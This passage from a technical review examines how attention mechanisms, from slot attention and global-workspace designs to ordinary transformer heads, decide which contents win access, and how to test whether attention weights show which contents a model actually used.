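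The second normalization weakens the guarantee but does not remove it. In *Attention that does not Explain Away*, Ding, Fan and colleagues (2020) applied the same two steps inside transformers and proved that each input's final weights, summed over all its readers, total at least $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of inputs. The first step makes each input's weights sum to 1. The second divides each weight by its reader's total, which is at most $N$ because no input gives a reader more than 1. With 196 inputs and seven slots, the average total per input is 7/196, and every input gets at least 1/196, a seventh of that average.

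Ordinary softmax has no such floor. In a small model that answers questions about images, Ding and colleagues found that most inputs had a total weight below $10^{-8}$. They call these inputs "explained away" and suggest that ignoring them may be acceptable for summarizing a text but harmful when every part of the input could matter.

An input can still have little effect on the slot that wins it. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) used seven slots to represent each camera view for a robot that learns by imitation. In one view, a single slot won 122 of the 196 image patches, mostly showing the table, while small slots covered a cube and a goal marker. If those 122 patches have equal weight, each contributes less than 1% of the slot's average.

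Using seven slots for 196 patches limits capacity in a way that ordinary self-attention does not. But when there are more objects than slots, several objects are blended in one slot rather than some being excluded, as happens in the attentional blink.

### What the method achieved, and what has replaced it

Locatello and colleagues scored object discovery with the adjusted Rand index, which compares the model's grouping of pixels with the true one. Random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 100. They left out the background. The datasets contain simple computer-generated scenes:

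| | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE, an earlier method | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet, an earlier method | 96.2 | 90.4 | – |
| Slots from a plain feed-forward network | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

The Tetrominoes score leaves out one of five runs, in which the model cut the images into stripes. Slot attention's larger advantage was in speed, as training on CLEVR6 took about 24 hours, compared with about seven days for IODINE. Performance dropped significantly when the softmax ran over the inputs instead of the slots, which is direct evidence that competition between the slots matters. But competition was not enough by itself, since the score on CLEVR6 fell to 75.5 without the learned matrices, recurrent update and normalization layers.

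Later work applied slot attention to photographs and video. *QASA* (2026) calls slot attention a mainstream approach and describes how DINOSAUR improved its results on real images by reconstructing the features of a pretrained vision model instead of pixels. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists versions for video, including SAVi, which keeps slots attached to objects from frame to frame.

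With pretrained features, the learned parts of slot attention seem to matter less. Joy and colleagues tested their stripped-down version on photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset. It scored 37.4 on mean best overlap, which averages how well the best-fitting predicted mask matches each object, while full slot attention scored 38.3. This is probably because the pretrained features already place regions of the same object close together, so simple clustering can group them.

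Other systems, however, are now much better at finding objects. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared slot methods with general segmentation models on crowded synthetic scenes in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* The best slot method had a mean best overlap of 29.9, while two segmentation models, HQES and SAM, reached 63.8 and 69.7. Those models learn from images that come with object masks, whereas slot attention was designed to learn without them.

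*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) finds that large vision transformers, especially DINOv2, learn which patches belong to the same object without any slots. So competition between readers can group inputs by object, but ordinary attention can also learn to do it.

### Too many slots, or two slots on one object

The designer normally fixes the number of slots in advance. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) was the first systematic study of this choice, which can cause a model to split or merge objects. Competition does not prevent splitting, since two slots can win different halves of a car and both help reconstruct it.

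*When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by merging slots. The method measures how much the attention of each pair of slots overlaps, merges the pair with the most overlap, and repeats until no pair exceeds a threshold. On Pascal VOC, merging only after training raised DINOSAUR's mean best overlap from 44.0 to 46.0, and merging during training as well raised it to 47.8.

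For some data, making slots compete for inputs does not separate the things they are meant to explain. In a photograph, most patches belong to one object, but in a sound recording, a loud source and a quiet one can be present at every moment. Houba (2026), in *When Attention Collapses*, points out that slots can then win different moments and still all describe the loud source.

Houba's remedy is to record what earlier slots have explained. The slots take turns, and each applies its softmax over the inputs, as in ordinary attention. Every input starts with an evidence score of 1. In the simplest version, a slot that gives an input a weight of 0.8 multiplies its score by 0.2, which lowers that input's logit for the next slot. On real audio mixtures, two or more active slots peaked at the same place in 29% of cases with standard slot attention and in 5% with this method. When slots took turns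 without the record, the figure rose to 93%. A version that reduced the evidence more gently did no better than standard slot attention, at 31%.

The record gives attention a memory of earlier winners, but its effect is the opposite of ignition's. Once one slot has used an input, that input becomes harder for the next slot to select.

### The second normalization hides how much a slot has won

Turning a slot's weights into a mean discards their total. If a slot wins only 0.001 of one input and 0.003 of another, dividing by their sum turns these weights into 0.25 and 0.75. The slot therefore gets as large an update as a slot that won much more of the input.

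Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler (2024), in *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, argue that slots need this missing information. Many clustering methods use the size of each cluster when they next assign points, so that a nearly empty cluster attracts fewer of them. Krimmel and colleagues replaced the mean with a sum divided by the number of inputs, which preserves each slot's total. In a second version, the model sets the scale from statistics gathered in training. They then tested models with 24 slots on scenes of up to 23 objects, far more than in training. The adjusted Rand index, again without the background, was:

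| Training | Mean | Scaled sum | Sum with scale from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 objects, 11 slots | 64.7 | 72.2 | 72.5 |
| Up to 6 objects, 11 slots | 64.0 | 70.9 | 71.1 |
| Up to 6 objects, 7 slots | 74.1 | 79.7 | 80.9 |

Both the sums and training with few spare slots did better in every row. When the score included the background, no method was consistently ahead. The sums failed more often on a simpler dataset, where two of five runs with each version divided the image into regions instead of objects.

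These results seem to contradict Locatello and colleagues, who found that a sum performed much worse than a mean. Krimmel and colleagues think the original test used an unscaled sum. In a stripped-down model studied by Joy and colleagues, an unscaled sum let losing slots shrink to zero until only a few remained active. The collapsed model had the highest adjusted Rand index of all the models, 49.9 against 18.6 for slot attention, because that measure ignores the background, but its mean best overlap was only 19.2.

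### Normalizing over both sides

Slot attention normalizes first over the slots and then over the inputs, and the second step changes the sums that the first one set. The Sinkhorn algorithm alternates the two steps until both sets of sums are correct. *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes slot attention as a single round of Sinkhorn, and further rounds as fully resolving the competition. On a task where the model reports each object's properties and its position to within a set distance, average precision rose from 53.1% with slot attention to 83.3% with the full algorithm.

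Even the full algorithm cannot separate identical slots. If a model's only two slots hold the same vector, they split every input evenly, and both receive the plain average of the whole image. Zhang and colleagues add a tiny amount of random noise, then adjust the scores to make the weights less even, which amplifies the noise until the slots take different inputs. This raised precision to 91.1%.

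Their method also learns how much total weight each input gives and each slot receives, which can reduce the influence of background regions and unused slots, so contents can again lose the competition for access. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (Nguyen, Takida and colleagues, 2026) instead adds "register" slots to absorb attention that would otherwise interfere with the object slots. A register slot is an attention sink in reverse, a query that takes an input's spare weight. If later steps ignored the register slots, the content they captured would in effect be excluded.

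In a transformer without a causal mask, there are as many queries as keys, so the Sinkhorn algorithm can make every row and column of the attention matrix sum to 1. Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021) built such models in *Sinkformers* and reported better accuracy on vision and language tasks. Ding and colleagues, however, found that extra rounds of normalization took longer and did not improve their results. Normalizing over all queries is also a problem for text generation, because each new token adds a query and would change the weights at earlier positions.

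With these weights, every position's total is exactly 1, so if one query takes 0.9 of a position, all the others together get 0.1. Sander and colleagues found that ordinary softmax weights move closer to this balance during training, but that cannot be true of a head with a strong attention sink, where one position's total can run into the hundreds. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) notes that Sinkhorn spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, while softmax concentrates it on a few. The even spread makes a Sinkhorn head less like a workspace, because broadcasting one position's content to 1,000 queries would require giving that position a total weight close to 1,000.

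## Build one contest for a shared store

If a model first copies a content into a store that 1,000 readers all read, the content can reach all of them without its original position receiving a total attention weight near 1,000. Contents then compete to enter the store, and one that loses is unavailable to every reader.

### Writing to the store and reading from it

In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) built such a store into several kinds of neural network. They call the competitors specialists. These are the positions in a transformer, or separate modules in other networks. The workspace is a few vectors, called slots, that the model updates at every layer or time step.

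In the write step, each slot computes a query from its current content, and each specialist supplies a key and a value. As in an ordinary head, a softmax turns the specialists' logits into weights, and the weighted sum of their values becomes the slot's new material. In one version, only the $k$ specialists with the highest logits may write. Two learned gates then set how much new material enters the slot and how much old content stays, so content from an earlier winner can remain in the slot. In the read step, every specialist computes a query, applies a softmax over the slots and adds the resulting weighted sum to its own vector.

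Suppose three specialists have logits of 2, 1 and 0 for a single slot, and their values are 10, 20 and 30. If only the top two may write, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the new material is 12.7. If we ignore the gates, all three specialists then read 12.7, because a softmax over one slot always gives it a weight of 1. The third specialist's 30 reaches no other specialist at this step, whereas in an ordinary head another query could still have given it a large weight.

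Unlike an input in slot attention, a specialist can lose at every slot, because each slot divides its own weight among the specialists.

The store also saves computation. For an image of 256 patches, an ordinary head compares 65,536 pairs. With eight slots, writing and reading take 2,048 comparisons each.

### What a limited store achieved

In one of Goyal and colleagues' experiments, a transformer had to decide whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle. It learned faster and became more accurate with a workspace than without one. The advantage was much smaller on CATER, which involves tracking a possibly hidden object through a video. The ordinary transformer was 70.8% accurate, compared with 71.3% when all specialists could write to the workspace and 71.1% when only the top five could. These differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the scores. Slots were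 also hardly scarce, since ten groups of frames competed for eight of them.

The best evidence that the limit matters comes from a task of predicting how balls bounce. Goyal and colleagues added a workspace to SCOFF, an earlier network whose modules exchange information in pairs, and varied the number of slots. The adjusted Rand index, again multiplied by 100 so that a perfect match scores 100, shows how well the network separated the balls:

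| Slots | Adjusted Rand index | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 27.6 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 48.7 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 91.5 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 89.1 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 35.1 | 0.080 |

Goyal and colleagues interpret the decline in performance at ten slots as support for a limited channel. But two slots performed worse than no workspace, so the limit has to suit the task.

On questions about the shapes in an image, a model that reset its workspace at every layer learned significantly more slowly than one that kept it. Replacing the workspace with a second round of self-attention made performance significantly worse, so the benefit did not come just from letting information pass between positions twice.

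Butlin and colleagues objected in 2023 that these modules were not clearly specialized, since most processed tokens or parts of an image and all contributed to one task in similar ways. The objection is strongest for the transformers, where a specialist is just a position. It is weaker for an image generator that Goyal and colleagues split into four mechanisms. With a workspace, one mechanism became active for digits, another for the gaps between them and a third for the areas above and below. The mechanisms did divide the labour, but they were still far from separate systems for vision, memory and movement.

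In their language model, the shared store could hold twice as much as the mechanisms that wrote to it, although a workspace should hold less than its modules do together. Each of the four mechanisms had 256 numbers per position, 1,024 in all, while the two slots had 1,024 each. Any scarcity therefore had to come from the rule that selected which mechanisms could write. The version that let only two of the four write did best.

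### Connecting modules that are already specialized

In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2020), Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai propose starting with networks that already handle different kinds of data, such as images and text. Each network has its own latent space, a compact code for its data. The workspace is another latent space, smaller than all of these combined, that learns to translate between them. An attention mechanism selects what enters the workspace by comparing a query for the current task with a key from each network. VanRullen and Kanai left open how this mechanism would learn to select well, but they suggested several possible training signals, including reward and the system's own learning progress.

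VanRullen's group has since built the translation part and some of the selection. The model in *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025) has one coefficient for an image and one for a list of attributes such as colour and size. Setting the image coefficient to 0 and the attribute coefficient to 1 makes the model reconstruct an image from the attributes alone, while setting both to 0.5 blends the two. The researchers chose the coefficients in this demonstration, so the two sources did not compete.

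Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, added a learned selector to a workspace they had already trained and frozen. The selector made the system more robust when some inputs were corrupted, and what it learned also transferred to a new kind of input. Because the workspace was frozen, the improvement must have come from selection. But the selector weights whole modalities, such as image against text, so it does not make two objects in the same image compete.

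### Whether the Perceiver is a workspace

In *Perceiver* (2021), Jaegle and colleagues used a similar bottleneck to save computation. A small set of latent vectors queries a much larger input, such as the 50,176 pixels of an image. Self-attention layers process the latent vectors, which then query the input again. A later version, Perceiver IO, can handle several kinds of input and output.

Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022), in *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, argue that this design meets four requirements of the theory: it can work with a changing set of modules, attend to them selectively, and both maintain and manipulate information over time. They trained a small version on images of digits and compared it with versions that lacked one or both kinds of attention. Cross-attention carries information between the modules and the workspace, while self-attention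 works within the workspace. The scores are fractions of correct answers:

| Model | Digit moves to a new place | Distractor digit added | Recall two steps back, with distractor | Cue-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Perceiver | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| No self-attention | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| No cross-attention | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

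The first column shows that cross-attention helps the model handle digits in new places. The evidence for the other requirements is weaker. The full model did worst of the four at naming a digit beside a distractor. Cue-recall, in which the model had to add or compare the digits at marked places, should test all four requirements, but the model did no better with self-attention than without it. The workspace had four places for four image regions and one output module, so the task did little to test its capacity.

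Chalmers finds the general idea plausible. He writes that the smaller space connecting the modules of such systems "looks a lot like a global workspace".

Butlin and colleagues accept that the Perceiver arguably has modules, a bottleneck and attention that depends on its current state. Their main reservation is about broadcast, because each input to Perceiver IO specifies a particular kind of output, so only one output module acts on the workspace, and the input modules generally receive nothing back. The number of cross-attention layers also limits how many inputs the system can process in sequence before it must start afresh.

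The disagreement is partly about which system is meant. Juliani and colleagues tested a version that writes back to its modules at every time step, while Butlin and colleagues assessed Perceiver IO as its designers built it. The rest depends on how global a broadcast has to be. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine giving a conscious system an extra module that can send information to the workspace but cannot receive any from it. They doubt that this would matter for consciousness, which weakens the objection about input modules but not the objection that only one output module uses the result.

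### Tokens that compete across images

The *Associative Transformer* makes image patches compete to write to a small memory. Each vector in the memory supplies a query, and only the patches with the highest attention scores can write. Every patch then reads the memory and moves closer to the patterns stored there.

Unusually, patches from all the images in a training batch compete together. In the largest setting, the model selects 512 patches from a pool of about 32,800, so a patch can lose to one from an unrelated image. Each update keeps 90% of the old memory and takes 10% from the selected patches. A training penalty also pushes the model toward selecting a wider variety of patches.

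When the trained model classifies a new image, its memory is frozen. The patches can read from the memory, but nothing from the new image can enter it. The competition therefore determines which general patterns the model learns, but it doesn't select which part of the current scene becomes available to the rest of the system. That selection is the most important step in a model of access, and this design lacks it. The design still works well as an image classifier, since a six-layer version outperformed a standard 12-layer vision transformer.

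### Testing what the receivers do with a broadcast

A network can have specialized modules, a store and a broadcast, and still solve its task without using them. He and Wu (2026) developed a test for this in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* and applied it to AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module reads records of who holds which object, and another reads records of where each person is. The other two have no records and only compete for the workspace.

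AFGW runs four rounds for each token it produces. In each round, every module writes a packet of 640 numbers. A softmax divides the weight among the four packets and an empty option, which works like an attention sink with a value of zero. All the modules receive the same weighted mixture, which can change what they look up in their own records next. Modules can exchange information only through this mixture, which does not feed directly into the model's output.

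The question "Where is the football?" requires both kinds of record. The model can answer it in two ways:

- In recombination, the first module broadcasts the holder's name, and the second looks up where that person is.
- In relay, the broadcast already contains the final answer, and the receiving module passes it on.

Switching off the broadcast cannot distinguish these two possibilities, because the model would fail either way. So He and Wu replaced a packet with one from another input, chosen so that each possibility would lead to a different answer. In one example, the original records have Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The records behind the new packet have Bill in the kitchen with the football. After the swap, the model should answer "room" if it ignores the packet, "kitchen" if it relays an answer and "hospital" if it combines Bill's name with the original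 records.

The four main models gave the recombined answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases (97.2%), compared with 0.4% without the swap. He and Wu also checked the method on four small networks designed either to relay or to recombine, and it identified the right process in all 4,096 cases.

They then traced how the packet changed the answer. When they kept the swapped packet but restored the receiver's original memory queries, the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original broadcast and installed only the changed queries, they reproduced the effect of the swap equally often. The broadcast therefore affected the answer by changing whose record the receiver looked up.

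Two other models with a workspace used it differently. In each, one module could read all the records, and the output could read the workspace directly. Both models answered every test question. Replacing the broadcast to the modules changed none of 2,048 answers, and removing everything the modules received from the workspace left 2,017 correct. That module could do both steps of the lookup itself, so it didn't need the broadcast.

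Training could also turn recombination into relay. He and Wu trained two models with the same architecture, in which the sending module could read both sets of records. They scrambled the receiver's records while training one model, so only its sender could work out the answer. On intact records, both models answered at least 511 of 512 questions, and both failed without the workspace. After the swap, the model trained with scrambled records gave the relayed answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other gave the recombined answer in all 512. Scrambling only a quarter of the training examples made four further models relay most or all of their answers.

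These results show that an architecture diagram cannot establish what a broadcast does. The test is also limited, because it detects use whether or not the store is shared. Models in which each receiver attended separately to the other modules' packets gave the recombined answer in 410 and 399 of 512 cases. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary transformer from Alibaba, also showed the effect when it generated a name and later looked up that person's locker code. Replacing the name's vector raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. Ordinary attention can therefore carry content to a later step that uses it, without a common contest for access.

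### How to check a new design

A check has to look at what surrounds the softmax:

| | What supplies the queries | Places in the store | What reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | Every position | No shared store | The position that supplied the query |
| Shared global workspace | The slots | 1 to 10 in the experiments | Every specialist |
| Perceiver IO | The latent vectors | One per latent vector | The requested output module |
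| Associative Transformer | The vectors in memory | 32 or 128 | Every patch |
| AFGW | The question and the previous broadcast | One message | All four modules |

The first step is to count the stores that exist at the same time. Goyal and colleagues' design can keep a separate workspace for each position when a model must not read later text. A text of 1,000 tokens then has 1,000 stores, and winning a place in one does not reduce the space in the others. To test whether a store is shared, a researcher can raise one candidate's logit and check whether its rivals become less available to every module or only to one reader.

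Testing whether places are scarce means comparing their number and capacity with what the candidates could supply, then reducing the store or adding relevant contents until they no longer fit. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) proposes reducing the workspace of an artificial agent and predicts that its broadcast activity and accuracy should fall. Lower accuracy alone would be weak evidence of competition, because most networks do worse when they lose capacity. A more specific sign would be one content getting through intact while another is lost, rather than both becoming less precise. Whether consciousness requires scarce places is a separate question, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, like Chalmers, doubt that it does.

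Swapping the result's content shows which modules use it, whereas the wiring shows only which modules can read it. He and Wu tested this in a variant with three receivers, which held records of people's locations, colours and access rights. Swapping a single packet made all three give their own recombined answers in 84% of 1,024 trials. Removing the broadcast is a less reliable test. Two models with a second route between modules lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the broadcast was removed, yet swapping a packet changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined one.

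It also matters whether the contest affects the outcome, which can be tested by replacing the learned weights with equal ones and retraining the model. When He and Wu did this, AFGW answered 2,001 of 2,048 two-step questions, compared with 2,006 before, and still recombined what it received. Competition did concentrate the useful content in one packet, but the task hardly required this, because only two modules had any records and a message of 640 numbers had room for a blend. In versions trained on less data, the relevant module's packet received at least 0.956 of the weight on average, and this varied little across inputs. The model had mostly learned which module to select for each type of question, so the particular facts had little effect on which packet won.

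## Test whether attention weights show which contents were used

He and Wu's test with equal weights shows that even where a softmax controls entry to a shared store, the weights can be a poor guide to what the model needs. Weights in ordinary attention are easy to extract and draw as a heatmap over a text, and people often assume that a heavily weighted position is one whose content gained access. In 2019, two pairs of researchers disagreed about a weaker claim, that heavily weighted words are the ones responsible for a model's answer.

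### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly tests small recurrent networks, not transformers. These networks process a text in both directions and keep a vector for each word. A single softmax then weights the vectors, and the model answers from their weighted sum. Because each text involves only one competition and the answer depends on nothing else, this should be an easy case for the claim that attention weights show which contents were used.

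They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how much the answer responds to a tiny change in the word, and deletion, which is how much the answer changes when the word is removed. On film reviews, the weights had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, both correlations were about 0.1.

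Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights in the trained model. In one negative review, the word "waste" stood out in the heatmap. Shuffling the weights at random changed the model's output by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and found a set that emphasized "was" instead and gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words nearly determine the diagnosis and moving weight away from them changed the prediction.

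Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, used the same kind of network on the two-way classification tasks. They found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, and nobody had shown that any model would compute the substitutes. The substitutes were also easy to find, because the search could adjust about 179 weights for each film review and had to keep only one number fixed.

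They proposed several tests of their own. One was to retrain the network with equal weights. Another was to hand the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed cases and false alarms:

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews | Single review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
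| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Simple, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

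Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded two news tasks from the debate because equal weights did almost as well as learned ones. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the other tasks, the simple network did better with weights taken from the recurrent network than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent network's weights must contain some information about which words matter.

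The adversary in the last row is a complete model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the original's answers while using different weights. Versions of it matched the original's accuracy with clearly different weights, so Jain and Wallace were right that alternative weights exist. But the simple network mostly performed poorly with the adversary's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights can provide an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. So a large weight is some evidence that a position mattered, but it can't show that the model needed that position.

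### The same problem in transformers

Different weights can also give the same output in a transformer head. If four values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, equal weights give 25, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Real values have more entries, which leaves fewer ways to change the weights without changing the output, but a longer text adds more. With 1,000 positions and values of 64 numbers, a change in the weights preserves the output if it satisfies 65 equations, one for each entry and one to keep the sum of the weights at 1. The weights can therefore move in at least 935 independent directions. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that, in general, the output does not determine the weights once the text is longer than the head's dimension.

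However, the proof takes the weights as given. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that a head has to compute them from queries and keys, and finds that the size of the keys matters a great deal. With fixed keys of 64 entries each, changing the query can move the 1,000 logits in at most 64 independent directions. The head may therefore be unable to produce most of the alternative weights, which is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection.

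Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the weights directly by adding a bonus to the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four language models. The largest bonus raised average attention to these tokens by 16 to 24%. It had no effect on behaviour in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models, seemed to harm the larger Llama model, and had mixed effects in OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out. However, replacing such words in the text did damage predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive.

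That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports. They confirmed the extra attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. They also gave the same bonus to every head, including heads that don't use commas. The experiment does show that adding attention indiscriminately doesn't make a model use more of the available content.

### A large weight on a small value

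An attention head multiplies each position's value vector by its attention weight before the result reaches the residual stream. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.01 contributes a vector of length 0.009. A position with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.1, which is about eleven times as long.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of the whole contribution, $\lVert w f(x) \rVert$, where $w$ is the attention weight and

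$$f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

Here $x$ is the vector at the position, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value, and $W^O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. Including $W^O$ matters because it can stretch or shrink a value before it reaches the residual stream.

In BERT, the marker that separates two passages receives very large weights but contributes little, as expected of an attention sink. Its weight and the length of its $f(x)$ had a rank correlation of −0.69, so a shorter $f(x)$ tended to offset a larger weight. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT reduces the contribution of common words through their values. Rarer words had longer $f(x)$, with a correlation of 0.75, whereas rarity had almost no relation to the weights.

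Translation allows a check against known answers, because people have marked which German words correspond to which English ones. Matching each English word to the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer. Matching it to the word with the largest contribution lowered the error rate to 25.0%, compared with 28.4% for one conventional alignment program.

Length still leaves out direction. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and values of 10, −8 and 2. They contribute 5, −2.4 and 0.4, which add up to 3. Judged by length, the second position comes second in importance, but it actually pulls the output away from where the first one pushes it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take this into account by measuring how far each contribution points along the final output $o$:

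$$c_j = w_j \,\frac{\lVert f(x_j) \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert}\, \cos\big(o, f(x_j)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In the example, the contribution weights are 1.67, −0.80 and 0.13. They sum to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative or greater than 1.

For Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculated how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor explains:

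| Factors | First position | Later positions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Attention weight × relative length | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Attention weight × direction | 0.61 | 0.83 |

The contribution weight is by definition the product of all three factors, so these figures can't show that it predicts behaviour. A separate experiment tested this by setting the value vectors of chosen positions to zero in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the positions with the highest contribution weights damaged predictions most, and removing those with the lowest damaged them least. Raw attention weights were the worst guide of the four measures compared, even with the sinks left out.

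### A position no longer holds just its own word

After the first layer, the vector at a position also contains content from elsewhere in the text, so a weight on that position is partly a weight on other words. This probably explains some of what Jain and Wallace found. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that kept each word separate, the correlation between weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

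In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace content back to its source. Rollout multiplies the weights along each route from a word to a later position, then adds the products. To account for the residual stream, it first halves every attention weight and adds 0.5 to each position's weight on itself. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes this as $\hat A = 0.5A + 0.5I$, where $A$ is a layer's table of attention weights and $I$ is the table in which every position attends only to itself.

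Take three positions and two layers:

| Reader | Weight on position 1 | Weight on position 2 | Weight on position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2, layer 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Position 3, layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Position 3, layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In layer 2, the third position gives the second eight times as much weight as the first. But the second position had already copied a good deal from the first. After the halving, the first word contributes 0.05 to the third position directly, 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 through the second position, and 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.03 through what the third position copied in layer 1. The total is 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 for the second word.

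Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed better than raw weights did with gradients and with the effects of removing words. But rollout ignores the size and direction of the values and assumes an equal split between attention and the residual stream. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) notes can change the degree of mixing considerably. *On Identifiability in Transformers* found that words mix heavily, but that one can usually still tell from a position's vector which word it started from, with less success in later layers.

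### An audit in five steps

Suppose a text mentions that a parcel is in Lima, and a language model answers "Lima" when asked where the parcel is. The following steps test whether the model used what it held at the position of that word:

1. Read the weights on "Lima" in every head and set the sinks aside. A high weight shows that a head was in a position to draw on the word. It doesn't show how much the head took or which of the vector's contents it passed on.
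2. Correct for the value, the output matrix and the direction. This shows how far the position moved the layer's output, but a later head may ignore a large change and depend on a small one.
3. Trace the routes through earlier and later layers. The result is a list of places that may hold a copy, such as the full stop after "Lima". It cannot identify the content that travelled along a route.
4. Ablate the position by setting its value to zero and leaving the queries and keys alone, as *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* does. Deleting the word instead would hand its weight to the other positions and confuse two effects. If the answer fails, the model depended on something there, unless the failure comes from putting the model in a state it never met in training. If the answer survives, a copy may have supplied it.
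5. Swap in the value from the same text with "Oslo" in place of "Lima". If the answer becomes "Oslo", the model used the position's information about the city. This is the strongest evidence of the five because it predicts a particular new answer and not just a failure.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who only want to know which input words mattered should use input saliency methods, such as gradients, because these are designed to assign importance to inputs. But saliency methods don't show which head or position the content passed through, and the comparison with a workspace depends on that.

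Stopping after the first step can be misleading even when the weights look right. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on pictures in which people had marked the evidence for the answer. The deeper layers gave the marked regions more attention than the rest of the picture, even when the model answered wrongly. When Liu and colleagues used those layers' attention to highlight the same regions in the picture, accuracy rose in models from four families without retraining. The models had attended to the evidence but made too little use of it.

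*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports something similar for pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as an animal with three legs. The model attended to the right details, but memorized knowledge still strongly influenced its answers. Both studies used raw attention, so they don't show where the evidence was lost. The heads may have passed on too little of it, or later layers may have overridden it.

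### From use by one head to access

A content that passes all five steps has affected one answer. To be accessible in the workspace sense, it must also be available for report and for many different tasks. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* tests vision-language models for this broader availability. It adapts the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a vector inside a model into a ranking of the words the model is poised to produce. It treats a concept as readable when the concept's name ranks near the top.

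To test selection, the researchers took 100 photographs and wrote three questions for each, each pointing to a different object without naming it. They looked at the vector just before the answer in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. A layer passed for a photograph only if the requested object's name outranked the other two under all three questions. A ranking that ignored the question would always fail, and random rankings would pass one time in 27. Early layers of the model's language part almost never passed, but the rate rose sharply in later ones. The rise was much smaller when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, so most of the selected information came from the picture.

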